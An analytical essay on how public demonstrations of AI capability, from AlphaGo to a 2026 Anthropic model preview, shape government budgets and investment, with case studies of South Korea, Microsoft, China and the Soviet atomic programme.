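# Demonstration effects: how showing that an AI capability works can draw investment and attention

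## What is a demonstration effect, and how does it differ from a technical contribution?

A demonstration effect is a change in what others fund, build or regulate that comes from seeing a capability work, not from learning how it was done. In June 2025, for example, South Korea's government opened a competition among Korean companies to build a home-grown AI model with about 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best systems. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic previewed a new model, Claude Mythos. By September the Korean science ministry's budget proposal included 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for a separate programme aimed at matching the best systems. In October Ryu Je-myung, a vice minister, explained the change by saying that models had been improving at an exponential pace since Mythos and the gap had widened, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits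 AI push into two tracks*. His explanation was about how good the new models were, not how Anthropic had trained Mythos.

Mythos is a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict how a text continues. A program that does this well enough can also answer questions, write software and look for faults in it. Training takes computing power, or "compute", which comes mostly from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. More compute generally produces a better model, but each further improvement costs more. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, once illustrated this with AI-written computer programs. Increasing the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million raised the share that passed their tests from about 65 to about 75 per cent, and a billion dollars would apparently raise it only to about 80. Those figures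 are old, and CSET noted even then that users had beaten them by applying existing models more cleverly.

A frontier laboratory is a company that trains the most capable models of its time, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These companies are ahead of everyone else largely because they have more chips. Bae Kyung-hoon, the Korean science minister, said in July that domestic developers were getting state support worth roughly 500 to 735 GPUs. He said a model of Mythos's class would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs, at a hardware cost of about 3.5 trillion won (The Korea Times, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, 2026).

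### Seeing that, and learning how

A technical contribution is a method, dataset, code or model that others can use directly. Bae's ministry, for example, plans to make a security model for the public sector by training existing Korean models further on data about software weaknesses. The existing models are a technical contribution to the new one because the engineers start from them, which they cannot do with Mythos.

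Many results make a technical contribution and also have a demonstration effect. These are different ways of affecting others, and one result can do both. DeepMind published the method behind AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, and the program's 2016 victory also made headlines that reached people who would never read the paper.

An existence proof is a result that shows a thing is possible without showing how. The usual example is the atomic bomb, which Bostrom (2011) also used in *Information Hazards*, a catalogue of the ways true information can cause harm. He distinguished a data hazard, such as a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon, from an idea hazard, in which a general idea is all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He wrote that merely demonstrating that a bomb is possible sometimes makes it more likely that someone will try to copy it and succeed. He also described an attention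 hazard, in which the information is already public and the harm comes from drawing attention to it. The Korean case looks closer to an attention hazard. Any engineer in the competition knew that more chips make better models, and the people who controlled the budget learned from Mythos how much that mattered. But a demonstration effect need not be harmful. A government that writes a sensible safety rule after seeing a model work has also responded to a demonstration.

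The size of the effect should depend on the perception gap, the difference between what AI systems can already do and what decision-makers believe they can do. A minister who thinks no program can find serious software flaws by itself, when one already does, has such a gap, and a good demonstration closes it. A perception gap is easy to confuse with a bad forecast, which is a mistake about what AI will be able to do later. When critics questioned the design of his competition, Ryu asked, "What expert could have predicted a situation like this year's?" He was describing a failure to foresee how fast models would improve, and well-informed people can make that mistake as much as ignorant ones.

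The counterfactual is what would have happened without the event, which here means the Korean budget for 2027 if Anthropic had never shown Mythos. Pull-forward means making something happen earlier than it otherwise would have. If Korea would have bought its 10,000 GPUs in 2029 regardless, Mythos pulled the purchase forward by two years, and its lasting effect is those two years and whatever followed from them. Most disputes about demonstration effects in AI are about pull-forward, because hardly anyone claims that a field with this much money would have stood still.

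Economists used the phrase "demonstration effect" before it was applied to AI. James Duesenberry in 1949 and Ragnar Nurkse in 1953 used it for people who see what the better-off buy, want the same and save less as a result. Nurkse thought that this also happened between countries. Rius and Román (2021), in *Countries in the hamster's wheel?*, tested his claim on 133 countries between 1990 and 2012, using television ownership and internet use as proxies for exposure to foreign living standards, and found some evidence that greater exposure went with lower private saving. An AI demonstration can also change how people spend, but it does so by changing what a minister or investor believes is possible, whereas Nurkse's consumers never doubted that the goods existed and only came to want them. Political scientists use the phrase more loosely, for events in one country that prompt imitation in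 another, and the AI sense is closer to theirs.

Hype is harder to distinguish from a demonstration effect, partly because people disagree about what it means. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* reviewed the literature, interviewed experts in the EU and found no shared definition. Some people meant intense enthusiasm, and others meant a collective mood of anticipation. One scholarly definition covers any claim about AI's performance that lacks rigorous support. This definition gives the clearest contrast, because a demonstration effect requires a capability that works. A staged video of a robot that cannot do what it appears to do would be hype even if it raised a great deal of money. In practice, people often add unsupported claims to a real result within days, and investors may then be responding to both. Some writers also use "hype" for the excitement that follows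 a demonstration of real capabilities, which is a demonstration effect.

### Why the date matters

People who worry about advanced AI talk about timelines, meaning when they expect AI to be able to do most human intellectual work. If demonstrations attract funding, and funding speeds up progress, then demonstrations shorten timelines, which may or may not be bad.

In *What AI companies can do today to help*, published on Cold Takes in 2023, Holden Karnofsky argued for delaying such demonstrations. He thought that research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), protection of models against theft, and common standards with monitoring were all at a very early stage, and he hoped that public understanding of the risks would grow with time. He also feared that too rapid an increase in investment would bring many incautious companies into a race. He therefore proposed a default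 rule for labs: "The fewer flashy demos and breakthrough papers a lab is putting out, the better." He conceded that companies need to recruit and raise funds, and called his position a best guess and not clear-cut. He also disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The argument depends on somebody using the extra time. A year's delay is worth a lot if safety research and standards make a year's progress during it, but much less if everyone loses interest in the subject.

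People who welcome rapid AI development, or do not mind it, have two main reasons, both of which Karnofsky gave in a footnote. One is the balance of power. Someone who is content with how power is distributed between countries today, and fears that it will get worse, may want powerful AI to arrive while the "right" governments still lead. The South Korean government's version of this argument starts from discontent with the current distribution. At the ground-breaking ceremony for a data-centre complex in November 2026, President Lee Jae-myung said that even a minimal lag would condemn the country to catching up forever, according to AiF's *В Южной Корее построят гигантский ИИ-комплекс за 90 миллиардов долларов*, a Russian report citing the Yonhap news agency. Bae has compared frontier models to nuclear weapons.

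Drawing on military research, Bostrom argued that a leader should advance only as fast as it must to keep an acceptable lead. Discoveries leak, perhaps faster when the gap is wide, so a leader that rushes out new generations of weapons may gain no advantage and only speed both sides towards more destructive ones. This argument gives a country in Korea's position no reason to hold back, and it assumes that the leader can tell how large its lead is.

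The other reason is that later development might be more abrupt, because the world's stock of computing hardware keeps growing. If an AI able to do most human work appeared tomorrow, its owners could run only a limited number of copies. If the same system appeared decades from now, many people might run many copies at once, and society would have less time to adjust. This is usually called hardware overhang. Karnofsky replied that he saw at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI within ten years, and that the lack of preparation would matter more if it came that soon.

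The overhang argument also supports demonstration effects less well than it supports speed in general. It favours developing better software early, while hardware is still scarce, but a demonstration effect tends to increase spending on hardware. Of the 4.7 trillion won that Korea set aside, 3.85 trillion is for GPUs. If others respond to striking results in the same way, the stock of chips will grow along with the software, and the jump that people fear may not get any smaller.

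### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Officials' explanations are poor evidence of cause. Ryu gave his explanation while critics were calling his ministry's competition a failure, and pointing to a model that nobody could have predicted was a convenient answer. Better evidence comes from checking whether the decision came after the result, whether it was already planned, and whether new money was spent, though none of these checks proves a cause by itself.

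The order of events is the easiest to establish and mostly serves to rule cases out, since a model shown in April can't have influenced a budget fixed in March. Korea's budget came late enough to have been influenced. On 20 July, three months after the preview, Bae said that his ministry was still persuading the fiscal authorities and that "nothing has been decided yet". The cabinet approved the budget proposal on 1 September. By the middle of July, however, Washington had abruptly imposed export controls on advanced American models, including Anthropic's Mythos 5, as The Korea Times noted in *Korea to launch sovereign AI for cybersecurity this year* (2026). A country that fears losing access to foreign models has a reason to build its own, whether or not those models impressed it. The ministry had already discussed a change of approach with about ten experts in May and June, which may point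 to Mythos as the earlier prompt. Those experts came from major AI companies, which gain when the state spends more.

Documents or commitments from before a demonstration are needed to tell whether a decision that followed it was already planned. Korea had been paying for home-grown models since 2025, so Mythos did not create the policy. Bae told parliament in October that the ministry had first considered giving the frontier work to the two eventual winners of the existing competition (Seo, 2026, *프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐*, on the news site iNews24). The existing project offered each company about 1,000 GPUs, while the new one would offer 10,000 or more. The ministry opened a new call for applicants because giving the winners that much might look like favouritism. The change after April was therefore a roughly tenfold increase in scale. An internal plan from before April would show whether officials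 already had that scale in mind, but none is public. The same doubt applies to the money that followed OpenAI's release of its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. The release sent news coverage of AI up sharply, but coverage had been climbing since 2015, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

Governments and companies often announce the same money twice or rename an old programme, so the third check is whether the money is new. The Korean figures pass this check fairly well. Seo's *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입* (2026) reported in September that the ministry's AI budget was to rise by 84.3 per cent to 9.42 trillion won. The frontier programme is large enough to account for the whole increase of roughly 4.3 trillion won. The National Assembly passed the budget on 2 December with the 9.4 trillion won for AI intact, including 4.6 trillion for GPUs, data and training people, according to The Korea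 Times' *Science ministry's budget set at $22.5 bil. next year* (2026). Headline totals are less reliable. President Lee's figure of 21.3 trillion won, reported in November in Stan's *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (2026), also includes chips and data centres, while the ministry's share implies about 16.5 trillion for AI across the whole government.

The 4.7 trillion won is to pass through a new Future Fund, according to Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). That fund takes in excess tax revenue from a booming semiconductor industry. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026) reported that the government had proposed a fund of 162.3 trillion won for future industries and regional development, while the main opposition party wanted to use the windfall to pay down debt. Because Seoul had an unusual amount of money and was looking for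 uses for it, Mythos may have decided where some of that money went without making the government more willing to spend. Part of the programme is also still only promised, since participating companies must match the state's investment. One lawmaker put the private share at 11 trillion won, more than twice what the government is putting in.

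## How can a result that reveals no method change what others do?

Before a company or ministry funds a difficult project, it has to guess whether anyone could do the work, whether its own people could, what success would be worth, and how much it would lose if only a rival succeeded. A rival's result can change all of these guesses even if the rival keeps its methods secret.

### What a demonstration does to a budget decision

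Suppose a project costs $100 million and would be worth $1 billion if it worked, and the managers give it a 5 per cent chance. Its expected value (the payoff multiplied by the chance of getting it) is $50 million, so they turn it down. Then a rival shows a system that does what theirs was meant to do. The rival says nothing about how the system works, but the managers now give their own project a 30 per cent chance. That raises its expected value to $300 million, so they fund it.

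The managers' estimate could rise sixfold without their engineers learning any new technique because the original 5 per cent combined two guesses. Perhaps they saw one chance in six that such a system was possible at all, and a 30 per cent chance that their own team could build it if it was, which multiply to 5 per cent. The rival's result made the first guess a certainty and left the second unchanged, so the estimate rose to 30 per cent.

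The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought that the 30 per cent would rise too. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, he wrote that a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer changes his whole attitude and is already "some fifty per cent of his way" towards it. He compared this to codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know is that the message is not gibberish. The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, but the reasoning is plausible, since a researcher who knows that a problem has an answer is probably more likely to try again after ten failed attempts than one who doubts it.

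In the example, the managers break even at a 10 per cent chance of success, because a tenth of $1 billion is $100 million, the project's cost. A demonstration changes their decision only if it moves their estimate from below 10 per cent to above it. If they already put the chance at 40 per cent, they would have funded the project anyway, and a rival's success could at most make them spend more or start sooner. This is why arguments about ChatGPT depend on whether executives had a perception gap in 2022.

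A demonstration also has no effect if something other than doubt is holding the project back. If the team is weak and would have only an 8 per cent chance of solving even a problem known to be solvable, the project's expected value is only $80 million, less than its $100 million cost, and the managers still refuse. If the company cannot raise the $100 million, its managers' beliefs hardly matter. Computing power can be a limit too. However much people in Korea admired Mythos, they could not have built an equivalent without more chips.

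A rival's success can make a project less attractive. If the rival takes most of the customers, a second system might be worth only $300 million. A 30 per cent chance of building one would then be worth $90 million, and the managers would reject the project again. They would also reject it at the original valuation if the rival revealed that its system cost $500 million to build.

So far the managers lose nothing by refusing to invest. But suppose a company without the capability would lose $1 billion of its existing business to a rival that has it. Success is then worth $2 billion, the $1 billion the company would earn plus the $1 billion it would keep, and the break-even chance of success falls from 10 to 5 per cent. In general, the company should invest when p × (V + L) is greater than C, where p is the chance of success, V is what success would earn, L is the loss that success would prevent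 and C is the cost. If L were $3 billion, the managers would fund the project even if they thought it had only a 5 per cent chance of success.

Fear of falling behind can therefore change what others do even if their beliefs about feasibility stay the same. The loss from falling behind is also easy to exaggerate, since nobody can check its size before it happens. President Lee's warning about catching up forever implies a very large L, and a large enough L makes almost any project look worthwhile. Officials who want a budget have a reason to give such warnings.

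### An argument to use inside the organisation

Someone usually has to persuade the people who control the money. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates about OpenAI. The US Justice Department later released a heavily redacted copy of the email in its antitrust case against Google. According to Quartz, Scott admitted that he had at first been "highly dismissive". Cal Jeffrey reported in *Microsoft's multibillion dollar investment in OpenAI came from fear of falling behind* that Microsoft had taken Google's AI work for a "game-playing stunt". The phrase fits programs like AlphaGo, and if Scott had those in mind, some of the most famous demonstrations in the history of AI had failed to impress him.

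Less spectacular evidence changed his mind. He thought the automatic sentence completion in Gmail was "getting scarily good", The Decoder reported. When he looked into how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models, he became "very, very worried" and concluded that the gap was several years. Unlike Go, Gmail competes with Microsoft's email products, and a result probably persuades an executive more when it resembles something his company sells.

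Scott also wrote that Microsoft had very smart machine-learning people whose ambitions had been constrained. Such people may not need persuading. An engineer who was refused ten times the computing budget had only her own opinion to offer. After a rival succeeds, she can point to that success and is more likely to win the argument, even though her beliefs and technical knowledge have not changed.

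Nadella answered the same day and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. In the exchange, titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he called Scott's message a very good email that explained "why I want us to do this" and also why Microsoft would make sure that its infrastructure staff delivered. Paolo Confino (2024) wrote in *Fortune* that the exchange would ultimately kick-start Microsoft's investment in AI. Nadella's wording supports a weaker claim. He seems to have wanted the deal already, and Scott's account of the competition gave him a way to explain it to Hood. It is impossible to tell from two messages, one of them mostly blacked out, whether Microsoft would have signed without the email.

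### Attention and recruits

A demonstration can be an idea hazard if its audience lacked the idea or did not believe in it, or an attention hazard if they already knew of the idea. Bostrom explained that someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to choose from, so anyone who points to the most effective ones saves them most of the search.

A research field may have dozens of published approaches that could work but only enough money to pursue three of them seriously. When one approach produces a striking result, researchers elsewhere learn which existing idea to pursue, rather than a new one. For example, after OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, researchers may have taken up the existing idea of making language models much larger.

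Attention to one approach takes attention away from others, which may have been good ones. Savannah Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, a paper on AI hype, argues that misleading claims also reward some research directions over others. A rush of researchers into an approach is therefore weak evidence that the approach deserves their attention or that the result that attracted them was sound.

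Demonstrations can also draw people into a field before any funder has acted. A doctoral student choosing a topic takes a gamble much like the managers', but with four or five years of her time instead of $100 million. Reputation also matters. Bostrom observed that serious academics may avoid subjects that attract cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves, and that important areas may go unexplored as a result. A clear demonstration that a capability works should weaken the association with cranks, so that respectable people can work on the subject openly.

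New students need years of training before they can contribute. Experienced people can move at once, but they leave gaps where they came from, and laboratories competing for the same few hundred specialists may mostly raise salaries. I expect recruitment to be the slowest of the mechanisms and the hardest to reverse, because people who have spent years learning a subject do not leave it as quickly as investors do.

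### Funders who copy funders

A funder may never look closely at the demonstration. She may see that other funders have invested and conclude that they know something. Economists call the extreme form of this an information cascade, in which a person's best choice no longer depends on her private information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews three decades of work on the idea and explains it with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who choose in turn, each seeing what the earlier ones chose but not why.

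Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are investors looking at the same start-up, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and each one's private research is right 70 per cent of the time. Ann goes first and invests if her research is favourable. Bob sees her invest and infers that her research was favourable. If his own is favourable he invests too, and if it is unfavourable the two findings cancel out and he tosses a coin. Carol sees that both invested. Ann's research was certainly favourable and Bob's probably was, so Carol invests even if her own research is unfavourable, because the chance that the start-up is good is still about 57 per cent.

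She would have invested whatever her research showed, so the next investor learns nothing from her decision and is in the same position she was. Everyone after her invests too, and although they are all behaving sensibly, a hundred investments contain little more information than the first two. With these numbers, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about one time in four, however many investors follow. If they had shared their research instead of only watching each other, a large group would almost never choose wrongly.

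Cascades are also fragile, because Carol is only slightly in favour. A small amount of new public information can change her decision and that of everyone who reasons as she does. A demonstration may therefore matter most where funders have been refusing for years because other funders refused. One convincing result could release a lot of money even if it isn't especially informative. Similarly, a disappointing result could end a boom that began this way.

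It is uncertain how well this describes investment in AI. Investors talk to one another and read the same reports, which brings them closer to the case where everyone shares their research. Latecomers usually pay more for their shares, which discourages copying. Other people's money can also make a start-up more valuable by letting it hire staff and buy chips, so investors who follow may be responding to the money itself and not to what they infer about earlier investors' beliefs. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that such effects can strengthen a cascade or work against it, and that most real cases mix several causes. They do cite field experiments in which professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own information. But after a famous AI result, investors see the result and each other's reactions within days, which makes the two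 influences very hard to separate.

### What Hiroshima told Stalin

The atomic bomb is the usual test case for how much an existence proof helps others. Wiener wrote that the one secret America might have kept about the bomb, but gave to everybody, was that it could be built. He thought that once the scientific world knew this, other countries would need "merely a few years" to build one. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, which seems to support his view.

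But the Soviet Union had learned that a bomb was feasible long before Hiroshima, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). Before the German invasion of June 1941, two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material. In October 1941 a spy in London passed on the MAUD report, in which a committee of British physicists concluded that a bomb was possible. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist chosen by Stalin's government to lead a small Soviet project, read the report in late 1942 and judged a bomb much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design.

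Even American secrecy helped reveal the country's nuclear project. A New York Review of Books review of Holloway's book described a Soviet physicist who noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. Bostrom warned that people who discover an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable.

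Despite all this information, the Soviet project stayed small. In May 1945, the month Germany surrendered, Kurchatov and Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief who oversaw the work, asked for another 400 people at Kurchatov's laboratory, including support staff. Holloway estimates that the whole project then employed about 1,000 people or fewer. This was partly because of the war and partly because Beria did not trust his own spies. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's book, quotes a Soviet intelligence officer who recalled that Beria suspected the enemy of luring the country into huge spending on "work which had no future".

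The Soviet bomb programme expanded greatly after Hiroshima. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin signed an order creating a Special Committee under Beria. The order gave the committee its own budget and control over everything from uranium mines to the bomb, and forbade other organisations to interfere with its work or ask about it (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op*, 1945, in translation). Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like. You won't be refused." By 1951 the programme involved over 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe.

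Hiroshima could convince Beria that an atomic bomb was possible. He had doubted the intelligence reports, but the destruction of a city could not be disinformation. Kurchatov had the same reports and had accepted by 1942 that a bomb was possible. In terms of the budget example, Soviet scientists already had a high p, while their political leaders had a low one because they distrusted the source.

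The bombing probably changed L even more. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Stalin, Beria and Molotov, the foreign minister, had not understood how much the bomb would matter in relations between states. Stalin now feared that the United States would use its monopoly to shape the post-war settlement. Holloway says the bomb was more destructive than the Soviet leaders had expected, and he believes its use on Japan shocked Stalin. According to the 1995 article, Fuchs reported that the Americans planned to drop the bomb on Japan if the test succeeded, but Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no documents showing that Moscow knew of such a plan.

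German physicists more closely resemble Wiener's scientist, who learns only that the answer exists. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Werner Heisenberg how much money he would need for a bomb, and Heisenberg named a sum so small that Speer decided the physicists were not serious. In August 1945 Heisenberg and several colleagues were prisoners in an English country house, where the British had hidden microphones. When they heard about Hiroshima on the six o'clock news, Heisenberg suspected that some dilettante had fooled the Americans. By the nine o'clock broadcast they accepted that it was an atomic bomb, and they began to discuss how much fissile material it must have needed. Their wartime project had never settled that question, though as prisoners they could do nothing with an answer.

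Other things were also pushing the Soviet programme forward in 1945. Stalin had put Beria in charge in December 1944, which the Wilson Center reads as a sign that he was determined not to let the Americans get too far ahead. The end of the war freed people and factories. Three Soviet memoirs also say that at the Potsdam conference in July, after President Truman hinted at a new weapon, Stalin said the Soviet project would have to speed up. If they are right, Hiroshima confirmed a decision he had already begun to make. Yet the request for 400 people came just as the fighting in Europe ended, Holloway found no sign that Stalin's reported remark led to any orders, and the huge expansion came after 6 August.

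Even with belief and money, the Soviet Union did not build a bomb by 1947, the date Kurchatov first promised. In August 1945 it did not know where it would find enough uranium, and trouble at its first plutonium reactor later closed the reactor for a year. That December, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium supplies. But the Soviet Union found large deposits in its zone of Germany in 1946, and Holloway says prospectors found uranium in all sorts of places once it was a priority. The shortage would have kept the American demonstration from leading to a Soviet bomb within a year, but it did not do so over four years. A chip shortage may also delay a country without stopping it, although chip factories have to be built rather than found.

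Carnegie Quarterly's best estimate is that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. Espionage, the technical contribution in this case, therefore saved two or three years. Nobody has a comparable figure for Hiroshima, partly because it depends on what would have happened instead. If the Americans had tested the bomb in July and never used it, Stalin would probably still have heard of the test through his spies and wanted his own bomb, so the bombing may have brought the crash programme forward by only months. Without any American bomb, Kurchatov might have spent years asking for a few hundred people at a time.

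## Did AlphaGo's victories and DeepSeek's R1 make governments spend more?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround each other's stones. The game has more possible positions than the universe has atoms, so no computer can win by checking every line of play. In 2014, according to Quartz, people still expected that a machine would need another decade to beat the best players.

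DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014, took about two years to develop AlphaGo. The program learned Go through deep learning, a method in which a program works through many examples and adjusts its internal numbers until its guesses improve. One part of AlphaGo learned to suggest promising moves and another to judge which side was ahead, so it could search only the most promising lines of play. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. DeepMind kept the result quiet until 27 January 2016 to announce it alongside a paper in *Nature* describing the algorithms, according to Wikipedia.

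Between 9 and 15 March 2016, in a hotel in Seoul, AlphaGo played the South Korean Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. It won four of the five games, and all five ended in resignation, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. In May 2017, at a summit in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, AlphaGo won all three games against Ke Jie, then 19 and the best human player.

These dates make AlphaGo a useful test of demonstration effects. DeepMind had published its method six weeks before the games in Seoul, so computer scientists learned little from the games that they could use in their own programs. If governments reacted to the match, they were reacting to seeing AlphaGo win.

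### South Korea's trillion won

On 17 March, two days after the last game, the South Korean government promised to invest 1 trillion won in AI research over five years. Synced (2018) put this at $863 million and wrote that Lee Sedol's defeat had shocked Koreans. Part of the money was for a new research institute near Seoul that Samsung, LG and other private companies were setting up. The science ministry said it would support the institute's core projects once the companies had founded it, according to GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research*. President Park Geun-hye called it good luck that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught South Koreans how much AI mattered while they could still catch up (*Nature*, quoted in Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*).

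AlphaGo could have prompted the pledge, which came two days after the match, but officials cannot design a five-year programme that quickly. Gizmodo reported that the institute was already in the works and that AlphaGo's win had sped things up considerably. Some of the preparation may also have followed the January news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. In February, SPRi, a Korean software policy institute, published a report with money from a science ministry fund. *AlphaGo의 인공지능* (Kim, Ahn and Choo, 2016) explained how AlphaGo worked and warned that the human lead at Go might end sooner than people thought.

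The timing fits two explanations. If officials started planning in February because of Fan Hui's defeat, AlphaGo prompted the plan, and the match in Seoul only determined when it was announced. If they had started earlier for other reasons, AlphaGo helped launch an existing plan and perhaps increased its budget.

The South Korean government would probably have spent about three-quarters of the trillion won it pledged even if AlphaGo had never come to Seoul. Later in 2016 Lee Dong-wook, a researcher at KISTEP, the state institute that evaluates and plans research spending, counted 135.2 billion won already in that year's budget in *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*. The pledge averaged 200 billion a year over five years, 48 per cent more than the 2016 figure, but spending was due to grow anyway. On the existing course, Lee projected 142 billion for 2017, 145.4 billion for 2018, 155.1 billion for 2019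 and 166.4 billion for 2020. Together with 2016, that makes 744.1 billion. The pledge therefore added about 256 billion won (he rounded it to 260 billion), or roughly $220 million, over the five years.

The 135.2 billion won also covered much that had little to do with AlphaGo. Brain science and brain engineering received 47.6 billion, more than a third of the total. Machine learning, which includes AlphaGo's methods, received 2.9 billion, or about 2 per cent. Experts surveyed by Lee Dong-wook ranked machine learning the most important of the core technologies. He recommended that the extra money go mainly to machine learning, chips modelled on the brain, and what he called convergence intelligence. On the existing course, machine learning would have received only 18.9 billion won in five years, so even a tenth of the new money would have more than doubled its funding. A demonstration can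 affect how a government divides a budget more than it affects the total, and headline figures do not show this.

Lee Dong-wook described ministries and companies competing fiercely for the promised grants, with some applicants relabelling existing projects as AI. In August 2016 the government also made AI one of its national strategic projects, with a budget of 768 billion won. It is unclear how much of this was in addition to the trillion won. If most of it was, 256 billion won is far too low an estimate of the new money. But some overlap is likely, because the same government announced both sums for the same purpose, five months apart.

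A year and a half after the match, Korean academics thought that attitudes had changed more than research had. In the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal*, Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, said that investing in AI had become "a popular government catchphrase" and that officials had paid it little attention before. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a professor of computing at KAIST, a leading science university, said the technology itself had changed little, though government, business and the media had begun to see its importance. LG Electronics had also opened an AI laboratory that June, and the messaging company Kakao had teamed up with Hyundai. The professors described the kind of change in perception that a demonstration effect should produce, but two professors' comments to a newspaper are thin evidence about a whole government.

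Other governments' AI plans give a rough idea of what South Korea might have done without the match. According to a list SPRi later compiled, Japan launched an AI strategy council in April 2016, China issued a three-year AI plan in May, and the United States published a national research plan in October. An editors' note in Han, Kim and Kwon's *융합연구리뷰* (2019), a review from a Korean state research institute, credits the Seoul match with prompting numerous countries to write AI strategies. This is doubtful for Japan and China, which would have had to react almost as fast as South Korea did. It is also doubtful for the United States, where, according to the investor and computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, most people barely noticed the match.

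South Korea would probably have had an AI strategy by the end of 2016 or soon after. AlphaGo seems to have brought it forward by some months and made it moderately larger. This is the section's clearest case of a single event affecting the date, but the original pledge included only about 50 billion won a year in extra money.

### China's plan of July 2017

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The plan's targets for 2030 were for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation and for its core AI industry to have an output of 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion. The industry's output at the time was about 10 billion yuan, according to Laskai's *Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations a few weeks later.

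In his book *AI Superpowers*, Kai-Fu Lee traced all this back to Go. He wrote that more than 280 million Chinese had watched the games in Seoul, that the country had caught AI fever overnight, and that the government had issued its plan less than two months after Ke Jie resigned his last game. He called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened Americans in October 1957 and led to the creation of NASA. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, the American security analyst Gregory Allen argued that Sputnik had its effect on Americans because it showed them both that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it, and that AlphaGo showed China the same about AI.

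Both writers had reasons to like this story. Kai-Fu Lee ran a venture-capital fund in Beijing that could benefit from a national awakening to AI. Allen was urging Washington to spend more when the Trump administration had proposed a 10 per cent cut to the National Science Foundation's AI budget, and a rival's Sputnik moment strengthened his case.

Testimony from people closer to the plan is stronger evidence, but there is little of it. Two unnamed professors who had advised the government on the plan told the *New York Times* that the Go defeats had played a part. Quartz repeated their account, as did *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), an Oxford University study, which adds that officials had immediately begun to reconsider their AI strategy. Readers who see the Sputnik comparison in several places may think it has been independently confirmed several times, but most of the inside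 evidence comes from these two professors.

The match against Ke Jie in May 2017 can hardly have caused the State Council's AI plan, which came out about eight weeks later. A State Council plan has to satisfy many ministries, and that takes longer than eight weeks. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, noted in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) that the drafters had clearly added several sections and phrases to placate parts of the bureaucracy. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out, and Laskai thought that lower-level officials already knew AI was a priority. Ke Jie's defeat may have helped with publicity.

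The match in Seoul took place sixteen months before the State Council's plan, so it could have influenced it. It is unclear when drafting began, but documents that Ding collected show that related policies came earlier. China launched its "Internet Plus" initiative in 2015, before DeepMind had made AlphaGo's abilities public, and the AI plans of 2016 were tied to that initiative. Also in 2016, a plan for emerging industries placed AI sixth among 69 major tasks. Ding concluded that the State Council was formalising work already under way in ministries, provinces and companies, and that much of the plan had roots in older science policy.

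One entry in his list doesn't fit either account neatly. In July 2016, four months after Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo, the Chinese government announced fifteen scientific "megaprojects", which receive substantial funding. They included quantum communication and neuroscience but not AI. Officials added AI as the sixteenth only in February 2017, after the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed it. If AlphaGo had shocked Beijing as Sputnik shocked Washington, AI should have been on the July list. Its absence suggests that officials changed their minds more slowly, or that the change started lower down and took most of a year to reach the top.

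Between July and February, the White House also published its research plan for AI and a companion report on preparing for the technology's effects, both in October 2016. Ding found evidence that Chinese planners used American AI strategy in particular as a reference point for their own. The timing fits this influence at least as well as it fits AlphaGo's, and a government plan is a more natural model for another plan than a board game is. But both could easily have contributed, since officials who had watched AlphaGo win would have had more reason to read what the American government wrote about AI.

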